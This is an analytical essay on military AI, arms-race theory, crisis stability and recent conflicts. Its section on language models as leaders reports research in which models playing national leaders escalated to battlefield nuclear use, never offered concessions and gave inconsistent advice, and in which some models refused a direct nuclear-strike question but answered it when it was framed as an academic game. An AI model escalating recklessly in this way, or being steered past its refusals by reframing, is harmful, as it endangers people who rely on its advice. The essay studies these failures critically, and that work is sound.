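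*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) presents a diagram of causes and effects, without estimated numbers, in which an arms race may start once governments base their decisions on how their AI power compares with an adversary's. The paper defines sovereignty as the computing power a nation controls divided by all the computing power it uses. A state that uses 100 units and rents 80 of them abroad is 20 per cent sovereign. If it replaces the rented units with 80 of its own at home, it becomes fully sovereign without gaining any computing power.

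Few real programmes are so clear-cut. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of data centres and supercomputers, which an official described as "government-owned AI infrastructure", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that the Pentagon's budget also has a new $4.2 billion line called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure. Owning the machines makes the Pentagon less dependent on cloud companies, but Chinese planners will mostly notice that American forces are getting more computing power.

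Richardson knew his model was crude, and said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His states react but never plan ahead, bargain or bluff, which is why theorists turned to games of trust and restraint. The model has only two states, so it leaves out allies and the supplier whose threat raised *g*. It counts a hundred interceptors the same as a hundred missiles, which removes Jervis's distinctions. It also assumes that each side sees exactly what the other has, which is unrealistic for software. Above all, the model describes levels of arms and doesn't predict when states go to war.

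### Does "arms race" describe military AI?

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a memorandum on AI strategy. In the memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the name the Pentagon has used since late 2025, he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He ordered seven projects to set the pace. One is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.

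Several of Hegseth's orders put speed ahead of caution. Suppliers must be able to get their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't written into law, and Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" must be removed. He acknowledges the danger but writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system does what people intend. The memorandum gives no evidence for that judgement.

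It also names no rival country. Hegseth refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy" and claims an American lead, but he doesn't compare anyone's progress with anyone else's. The classified annex may do so. He says "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector is fueling the race.

Under the usual academic definition, that would count against calling it an arms race. Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations. The nations had to be roughly comparable in strength, and the growth had to come from competition between them rather than domestic forces. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms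 race they grow by more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25.

Scharre thought the United States and China were comparable enough to be in an arms race, but spent too little on military AI for it to count as one. One estimate for 2020 put American military research on AI at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He added that AI is a general technology with some military uses, more like electricity than a missile. He preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he still considered it dangerous.

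Overall military budgets five years later mostly support his view. In 2025 China's military spending rose by 7.4 per cent after inflation, its largest rise in a decade, and American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute. The American figure fell partly because SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, and Congress approved no new package for Ukraine that year. Even without the American fall, China's growth was below Wallace's threshold.

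Europe looks more like a race, at least on one side. Germany's military spending rose by 24 per cent, Poland's by 23 and Europe's as a whole by 14. Russia's rose by 5.9 per cent, its slowest growth since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though it has nearly doubled over the decade. Spending by India and Pakistan rose by 8.9 and 11 per cent respectively, which is closer to abnormal growth on both sides. But India spends almost eight times as much as Pakistan, and both increases were partly due to the fighting between them in May 2025, so much of the spending came after the fighting had begun.

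The Pentagon appears to be seeking a larger share of its budget for AI. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, or 1.3 per cent of $1.01 trillion, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). For 2027 it requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). That is 7 per cent of a $1.45 trillion total, though the two categories don't match exactly.

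More than half of that sum was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and the software that coordinates them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the office received $225.9 million in 2026 and that the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme.

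Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the $54.6 billion. All but $1 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate's draft spending bill, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, gives the group an additional $3 billion, a small fraction of the request but 13 times what the group had in 2026.

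The request alone would suggest that Scharre's spending objection no longer holds. On the money that Congress looks likely to approve, American spending on military autonomy is growing abnormally fast from a small base. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the overall budget the largest annual one in American history after inflation, but adds that it is only 3.22 per cent of national income, well below the Cold War average. The growth in autonomy spending establishes one side of a race. China publishes no comparable figure for its military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the growth is mutual, and without that Wallace's definition isn't met.

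Other measures settle little. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement about which ones matter, that a careful selection can support almost any story.

Johannes Späth, of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), objects to the word for a different reason. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that there are two contests. The United States and China compete to have the best models and the most computing power, and for them coming second is a serious loss that grows with time. Other states can get what they need for targeting, logistics or drones without building a leading model, because openly published models have caught up with the leaders within three to six months. Full sovereignty over the AI stack is out of reach for these states, so Späth advises them to stop running a race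 they can't win and bargain over the terms of their dependence.

This is useful advice for a government tempted to copy Washington. The account of the top tier is less convincing. If others can copy a leading model within months, it isn't obvious why second place should hurt China so much. Späth does say that followers have caught up in recent years but might not keep doing so. His argument also covers only models, not the weapons that use them. Two neighbours could run the same downloaded model and still race to put it in more drones.

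*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026), rejects the race even for the top tier, mainly because AI competition has no finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but a lead in military AI lasts only until the other side catches up, and the leader can speed that up by showing what works. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only way to win permanently would be to use a temporary lead to conquer or cripple the rival, and no American leader has told voters that this is the plan.

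They concede that some leads last. The United States has stayed ahead in stealth aircraft for decades, and the Dutch in the machines that print advanced chips. Both technologies depend on factories and know-how that are hard to copy. AI that improves itself could be another exception. If each improvement made the next one faster, a lead of a few months might become permanent. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of electricity and hardware to prevent that. People who expect improvement to keep accelerating have a much better reason to call the competition a race, and this disagreement probably matters more than the one about budgets.

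Arbel and Tokson also think that the word "race" does harm. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to speed up, then points to the rival's response as proof. They don't measure this effect, and China had its own reasons to invest long before January 2026. The memorandum better supports a narrower claim, that officials who believe in a race will use it to justify skipping checks, as Hegseth openly does.

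Militaries also cut corners on safety when they aren't racing a rival. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers in April 2000. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. If people stopped talking about a race, militaries would still face that sort of pressure, but they would have one less excuse for giving in to it.

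### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace's definition came from an attempt to answer this question with numbers. He looked at 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. In 28 of them the two sides had been in an arms race, and 23 of those disputes (82 per cent) ended in war. Of the 71 disputes without an arms race, only 3 (4 per cent) did. If these figures could be taken at face value, they would come close to proving that arms races make disputes more likely to end in war.

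Paul Diehl, an American political scientist, recounted the cases in 1983, and most of the difference Wallace had found disappeared. Wallace had multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so a very fast build-up by one state could count as an arms race even if the other's spending barely grew. Diehl required both states to have raised their spending by at least 8 per cent a year, on average, over three years. He also counted each world war once, where Wallace had split it into pairs of states and counted each pair as a separate war. By Diehl's count, a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars he counted did not follow one.

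In 1997, Susan Sample found that some of the disputes Diehl had classified as peaceful involved states that fought each other within the next five years. After she accounted for this, mutual build-ups were associated with a higher risk of war, and the link held when her later work controlled for other causes of war. It was much weaker after 1945, and nuclear weapons are one likely reason.

All these counts could mislead, because hostility between two states could produce both the arms race and the war. In an invented set of 100 disputes, 30 are between bitter rivals. Half of the rivals' disputes end in war, whether or not there is an arms race, and none of the others do. Arms races occur in 24 of the rivals' 30 disputes and in 7 of the other 70. As a result, 39 per cent of the disputes with an arms race end in war, compared with only 4 per cent of those without one, even though the races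 cause none of the wars.

Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl examined this in 2011 by comparing states inside and outside long-running rivalries. They found that arms races happen mostly inside rivalries. Within rivalries, arms races were still associated with a greater risk of war, mainly once the rivalry was well established. So rivalry explains a good part of Wallace's result but apparently not all of it. The finding doesn't rule out that governments arm because they already expect a war, but it does suggest that a build-up between old enemies deserves more worry than one between states with little to fight about. France and Germany can both build sovereign AI without much danger to each other, but the same programmes would be more dangerous in India and Pakistan.

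### The naval race between Britain and Germany

Germany's naval buildup before 1914 began partly as a bid for independence. German trade crossed seas that the British navy could close. In December 1899, during Britain's war against the Boers in southern Africa, British warships seized the German mail steamer *Bundesrath* on suspicion that it carried weapons for the enemy, but found none. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, used public anger over the seizure to get a law through parliament in 1900 that doubled the planned battle fleet to 38 battleships.

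In Richardson's terms, the incident raised Germany's *g*. But Tirpitz wanted more than protection from being cut off. Cruisers spread around the world would have suited the defence of trade, but he chose battleships concentrated in the North Sea, a short voyage from the English coast. He meant to make the fleet so strong that Britain would have to make concessions to Germany elsewhere rather than risk fighting it. Britain imported much of its food and had a small army, so it could not treat a large battle fleet nearby as defensive, whatever Berlin said about trade.

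Britain reacted strongly because it wanted superiority and not just control of its own navy. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and well armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own large fleet of them. That gave Germany a chance to catch up, and from 1908 it began building four large warships a year. The next year the British Admiralty feared that German yards were secretly building ahead of schedule. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight ships in one year. The feared acceleration mostly did not happen. British officials had misjudged how fast a rival was building enormous steel ships in known dockyards, and a rival's software will be much harder to count.

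Cost kept the naval race from becoming the kind of runaway build-up that Richardson's equations produce when *kl* exceeds *ab*. The ships strained both countries' budgets, and Germany also needed money for its army as France and Russia grew stronger. In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a limit on shipbuilding, but the talks failed because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in a European war and Britain wouldn't give one. Germany shifted its spending towards the army anyway. By the summer of 1914 Britain had about 29 modern capital ships to Germany's 17, and the two governments were getting on better than they had for years.

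A crisis between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, unrelated to battleships, still led to war in August 1914. Historians such as David Stevenson give more weight to the race between the armies, which was speeding up as the naval race slowed down. The German fleet mattered mainly through its effect on alliances. It helped to push Britain into agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, although the immediate subject of both was colonial quarrels. By 1914, British naval planning assumed cooperation with France. When Germany invaded Belgium, Britain entered the war against it. The British navy then blockaded German trade for more than four years, which the German fleet was supposed to prevent.

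## Whether military AI makes crises and wars harder to control

Most arguments about AI and escalation still rest on the ideas of American strategists who began to ask in the 1950s whether two frightened governments might start a war that neither wanted. In the naval race before 1914, Britain and Germany had years to respond to each other's battleships, and neither fleet could have won a war by sailing a day early. Nuclear missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour, which leaves governments far less time to respond.

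### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Arms-race stability is the degree to which neither side has reason to start or speed up a build-up. A weapon can strengthen one while weakening the other.

During the Cold War, missile submarines gave an enemy less reason to strike first, because they couldn't easily be found and could hit back after an attack. But they also fed the arms race, because they were expensive new weapons for the other superpower to match. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) uses them as an example of how worry about crises can fuel an arms race. Missiles with several separately aimed warheads were harmful in both respects. They came out of the arms race, and they rewarded whoever fired first, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their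 silos.

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a disarmament treaty could make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. If the country has 200 missiles, the enemy can reduce them to 100 by firing 200. If it has 400, the enemy must fire two at each, or 800 in all, and if it has 800, the enemy must fire three at each, or 2,400. A treaty that cut both sides from 800 missiles to 200 would slow the arms race but leave each side with enough missiles for a successful first strike.

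AI-guided defences around airfields might make crises more stable but worsen the arms race, as submarines did. They would make a surprise attack less likely to work, which would give the rival a reason to build more missiles.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, there has never been one agreed definition, and governments don't always want stability. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk, with the destruction of targets "incidental". A government that wants to frighten its rival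 into backing down may prefer a crisis that looks hard to control, and might automate its weapons for that reason.

### Why fear of attack can start a war

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) analyses how two rational players could each become more likely to attack because of what they think the other fears. A simplified example with invented losses illustrates the basic logic.

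Suppose a government loses 40 if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does, and neither side loses anything if both wait. If the government thinks the chance of an attack is *p*, its average loss from waiting is 100*p*. Striking first loses it 40 whether or not the rival would have attacked, so the government does better to strike when *p* is above 0.4.

| Case | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck | Cost if both wait | Strike if *p* is above |
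|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0.40 |
| AI makes a first strike more effective | 20 | 100 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sturdier forces survive an attack better | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both changes together | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.33 |
| The government is losing while it waits | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.33 |

Software that finds enemy launchers more quickly might lead to the situation in the second row, where a suspicion half as strong is enough to justify an attack. Dispersed aircraft and buried command posts might lead to the situation in the third. A government that buys both the software and the protection becomes slightly more willing to strike than before, even though its own forces are safer.

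Each government's fear of attack can also raise the other's estimate of *p*. Suppose each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival wants war anyway, and that each percentage point in the rival's own estimate of being attacked adds half a point to the chance that the rival attacks first. As each government allows for the other's fear, both estimates rise from 10 per cent to 15, then 17.5, and settle at 20. If weapons that reward speed make each side more likely to act on its fear, so that each point adds 0.8 of a point, the estimates settle at 50 per cent. That is above the first threshold in the table, although neither side wants war any more than before.

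A low threshold does no harm between countries that trust each other. Britain and France could have a threshold of 0.2 indefinitely without danger, because neither thinks the other is anywhere near that likely to attack. Secure nuclear forces raise the threshold. If the victim could still destroy the attacker's cities, striking first might bring a loss of 95, and a government would gain by it only if it were almost certain of being attacked.

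### How AI could push a crisis towards war

Some fear that military AI will give leaders less time to decide. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how a country that expects to lose a fast conventional war might plan to fire its nuclear missiles on warning, before enemy warheads land, or let field commanders fire without asking. People also rely more on snap judgements when hurried. But Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also gives reasons to doubt that AI would have this effect. Nuclear war plans already cover sudden conventional defeat, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. The United States declared in 2022 that a human would remain involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These points are less reassuring about conventional war, where Hegseth's January memorandum ordered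 AI agents for tasks ranging from campaign planning to strikes.

A second argument is that rivals can't count each other's autonomous weapons. Altmann and Sauer note that the difference between a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may be a checkbox in its software. The two look identical from outside, so a cautious rival has to plan for the autonomous version. In the example above, this raises *p* without changing the costs. Uncertainty about how well the other side's defences will work can also make an attacker hesitate. However, a state can't deter anyone with a capability that nobody believes it has. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026) recounts a thought experiment by Horowitz in which American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Moscow had believed this, it alone would have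 chosen between peace and war. But Moscow might well have taken it for a bluff and sent its ships across, and the American ships would then have fired.

AI may also make governments more willing to use force by putting fewer soldiers at risk. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that soldiers' deaths are a large part of what makes starting a war politically difficult, and that autonomous weapons reduce that difficulty. They expect more small clashes between strong states, some of which could grow, and more invasions of weak states, whose people may turn to terrorism because they can't inflict losses on the battlefield. Their argument doesn't depend on the weapons malfunctioning, and it gets stronger as the weapons improve, even if fewer civilians die in each war. Altmann and Sauer add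 that swarms of cheap drones attacking from many directions would be hard to stop, which gives an advantage to the side that attacks first. The main objection is that a government that has lost only machines may feel less need to retaliate, and researchers have tested this in wargames.

The most serious possibility is that military AI could help a state find its enemy's hidden nuclear forces. A nuclear state's safety depends on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz describes drones that follow mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors that detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. If a state thought it could destroy most of its enemy's missiles, the loss it expected from striking first might fall from 95 towards 40, and the enemy would know this.

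Horowitz doubts that a disarming strike will be feasible soon. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the locations to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the enemy tried to hide them. Submarines would be hard to track because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly, and a single missed submarine could still destroy several cities. But Altmann and Sauer argue that the mere possibility of such a strike would make nuclear rivals more nervous. Horowitz expects states that doubt their own nuclear forces, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, to take the greatest risks with automation. Russia has spoken of an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, Poseidon, although experts dispute how far along it is. The danger may therefore come from a weaker state protecting its weapons recklessly, even if no stronger state plans to attack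 them.

Automated systems may react to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists these "flash wars" among the common fears about military AI. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two swarms operate close together during a crisis. One mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and counter-attacks in a split second, and the other responds. Neither side could have tested how the swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software. Civilian algorithms have already spiralled out of control in similar ways. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs pushed a biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon, and automated trading played a large part in the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010. Two hostile armies have no equivalent of the authority that could suspend trading on the stock exchange.

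This scenario can arise only if both sides have autonomous swarms, place them near each other and let them fire without permission. Altmann and Sauer accept that it can't arise against an opponent that has no such weapons. Commanders also have a reason to keep people involved, since a swarm that fires too readily may destroy their own forces. The strongest pressure to remove people will probably come in defence against missiles and drones, where waiting for a person to decide can mean losing a ship.

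### How AI could steady a crisis

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system signalled an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. A better machine might not have raised the alarm, though people usually tell the story as a warning against machines. Software that quickly compared satellite, radar and other data could rule out false warnings and give leaders more time to think before a missile arrived. Machines also don't get tired or angry, and Horowitz points out that human mistakes kill many people in war.

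A warning system would be hard to train because no country has records of a large missile attack for it to learn from, so its developers would have to invent the data. An officer in Petrov's position might also trust a good system too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Horowitz gives the example of American Patriot missile crews who fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 because their system had misidentified them. In an experiment he describes, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid missed, and followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that were always right.

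Horowitz expects users to trust a technology too much at first, too little after some failures, and finally about the right amount. On this view, the most dangerous time is when armies are enthusiastic enough to field a system that still fails often. Distrust can also be dangerous, because officers may ignore a machine that has correctly identified a false alarm. He thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, which is fair because nuclear states have barely begun to use AI in their nuclear systems.

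AI could also calm a crisis by showing that a rival is not preparing for war. In 1909, better intelligence on German shipyards might have spared Britain from building some of its eight new battleships. But the same surveillance also helps militaries select targets. It reassures both sides when it covers things that are hard to destroy or slow to use, such as shipyards and army camps far from the border. Knowing exactly where a rival keeps its nuclear launchers may tempt a country to attack them, and the rival may be terrified of such an attack.

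### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the Pentagon, ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, a new form of Schelling's manipulation of risk. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The exercise makes accidental escalation by machines more plausible, but a single exploratory game is not enough to estimate how often it would happen.

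Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, designed wargames to isolate a single cause. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Some teams were told the aircraft had a crew and others that it was a drone, but the account was otherwise the same. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose retaliation, and no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, according to the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on a talk he gave. Seven teams are too few for statistics, but he could compare the teams' discussions as well as their decisions.

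In real incidents too, states seem to treat drones as machines they can destroy without starting a war. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack and launched no air strikes. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) contrasts two kinds of Russian incursion into NATO airspace. NATO countries usually try to shoot down Russian drones, but when three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

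Lin-Greenberg thinks drones will lead leaders to use force more often because they have less to lose, even if each clash is less likely to grow, so he doesn't conclude that drones prevent war. The total risk depends on both the number of clashes and the chance that each one leads to war. Suppose two rivals would have ten clashes between crewed aircraft over some period, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is about 40 per cent. If drones cut the chance per clash to 1 per cent, the total risk is about 33 per cent with 40 clashes and 45 per cent with 60. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could therefore be right about the number of clashes and Lin-Greenberg right about what happens after each one.

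Lin-Greenberg's wargames also involved the loss of a reconnaissance drone, in which nobody died. A drone that kills thirty soldiers gives their government the same reason for anger as a piloted bomber would. The games didn't test AI either, and Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that the effect of more autonomous drones is still an open question.

### Language models as leaders

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the best-known early study, published by Rivera and colleagues in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as leaders who could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and without an obvious pattern,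 but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

Those models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear-armed superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that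 model knew what had happened.

Both sides made nuclear threats or raised their nuclear alert level in 95 per cent of games. The models also used nuclear weapons on the battlefield, which no real government has done since 1945.

| Model | Games with battlefield nuclear use or worse | Games with a threat of all-out nuclear attack or worse | Games in which its action became all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
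| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes accidental escalation. Gemini chose all-out war once, but both times GPT-5.2 reached it, the program's accident rule had raised a choice that was already extreme. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but in the whole tournament none chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing badly. That is worrying because concessions can end crises. Kennedy helped settle the Cuban crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey.

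GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. In games without one, it lost to the other models every time and rarely used nuclear weapons. When a scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of them. The last row of the first-strike table shows a similar effect. A player that is losing while it waits will strike at a lower perceived risk of attack. If waiting means certain defeat, and the loss from defeat is greater than 40, the player will strike even when it expects no attack. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

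Other studies have found that a model's choice can depend on details unrelated to strategy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last round of a contest between two fictional countries and changed only the language. One country had nuclear weapons, and the other had no way to retaliate. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike but answered when the study presented the same choice as an academic game.

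The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which used 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The nuclear options made up between 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE and 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models, though nearly all of GLM's were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. Seven of the eight models picked nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues can't tell whether this is sound strategy for a weak state or a prejudice learned from the news.

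The models' inconsistency is the finding that should concern a defence ministry most. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. An officer who asks once may take the answer as considered advice even if the model would answer differently the next time.

None of these results gives the probability of a real nuclear war. The models faced no real consequences and no objections from officials, and Payne's games always produced a winner, which may have rewarded boldness. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of diplomacy. In the studies by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, models made the decisions, whereas Central Command used Claude in Iran to prepare assessments and simulate battles. Simulations are much more useful for finding faults in a particular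 model before an army relies on it than for estimating the risk of war. For example, they can show that a model never proposes concessions, which a staff officer asking it for options might not notice.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, two weeks after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagree about how many. Over the next few days both sent large numbers of drones across the border, the first time two nuclear-armed states had fought each other in this way. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan struck Indian bases. A ceasefire began the same day.

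Lin-Greenberg's account fits the middle of this exchange. Drones let both governments attack over a wide area without risking pilots, and neither treated losing a drone as it would have treated losing a crew. But the fighting didn't stay at that level. The most dangerous step was the use of missiles on 10 May, which the drone attacks may have helped provoke or may only have preceded.

AI had little visible role in the most important decisions. Indian officers later said that the army had used it to combine intelligence and help identify targets. Some of India's Israeli-made loitering munitions can home in on radar signals, but that is an older and simpler kind of automation. People chose the missiles' targets. Leaders took each large step hours or days after the last, while in telephone contact with foreign diplomats, and no public evidence suggests that automated systems triggered each other.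 The exchange is good evidence that drones and missiles can widen a crisis between nuclear powers very quickly, but it offers little evidence about whether AI makes such a crisis harder or easier to control.

### The war with Iran

AI played a much larger part in the American campaign against Iran, where Maven sped up the choice of targets. The Lowy Institute says that analytical judgement did not suffer, but offers no evidence. The strike on the school in Minab is a reason to doubt that claim, though American responsibility for the strike doesn't by itself show whether Maven proposed the target, old data misled the planners or a person made the mistake.

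Aircraft and missiles destroyed the targets, and AI shortened the work of deciding where to send them. This probably mattered less at the start of the war, because the United States chose the date of the attack and its planners could have prepared many of the first day's fixed targets in advance, with or without AI. AI makes a bigger difference against mobile missile launchers and after the prepared list runs out.

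The first-strike example suggests that AI contributed to the outbreak of the war if American leaders attacked because they believed Maven would let them destroy Iran's launchers before Iran could use them. That belief would have made striking first seem less risky. No public account establishes that they reasoned this way, and governments have started air wars for decades without such software. Automated systems reacting to each other are an even less likely cause, since Iran had no system comparable to Maven.

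AI may have had more effect on the war once it began. A campaign that moves so quickly leaves the other side little time to offer terms between attacks, and may destroy the communications its leaders need to order a halt. But the fighting has continued for months since the opening strikes, giving both governments plenty of time to negotiate. Iran also widened the war without needing advanced AI. Its best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

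The two conflicts also differ in too many ways for a simple comparison. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons and stopped fighting after four days, while the United States fought a longer war against an opponent without them. Nuclear deterrence, war aims and outside pressure could each explain that difference even if AI had no effect. Records of how long American officers spent on each target that Maven proposed, and how many they rejected, would help to isolate AI's effect.

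## Whether national control itself makes conflict less stable

In November 2026 Poland bought Maven from an American company. Suppose it had instead built a Polish system that found the same targets at the same speed. A Russian general would have the same reason to fear a sudden Polish strike either way, so that fear is an effect of the software and not of who controls it. The two systems would differ in who could stop or alter them, where their servers were, how long armies had used them and how easily they exchanged data with allied systems. Only the consequences of those differences count as effects of sovereignty.

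Without this comparison, critics can blame sovereignty for nearly every danger of military AI. Real programmes are hard to compare this way because a government that builds at home may get less for its money, or may gain factories that can keep expanding in wartime. None of the wargames described above compared a bought system with a home-built one, so the case on each side rests on reasoning and a few real episodes.

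### More governments that can act alone

Leo's encyclical discusses deterrence among many actors in paragraph 204. Part of the problem is that any two armed states can have an accident with each other, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of states. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* states, so 3 states form 3 pairs and 8 states form 28. Suppose each pair has a 1 per cent chance each year of a dangerous accident, such as a drone attacking a patrol on the wrong side of a border, and that the accidents happen independently. The chance of at least one accident in a year among *m* pairs is then 1 − 0.99<sup>*m*</sup>.

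| Case | Pairs that matter | Yearly chance of at least one dangerous accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 states, all hostile to one another | 3 | 3% |
| 8 states, all hostile to one another | 28 | 25% |
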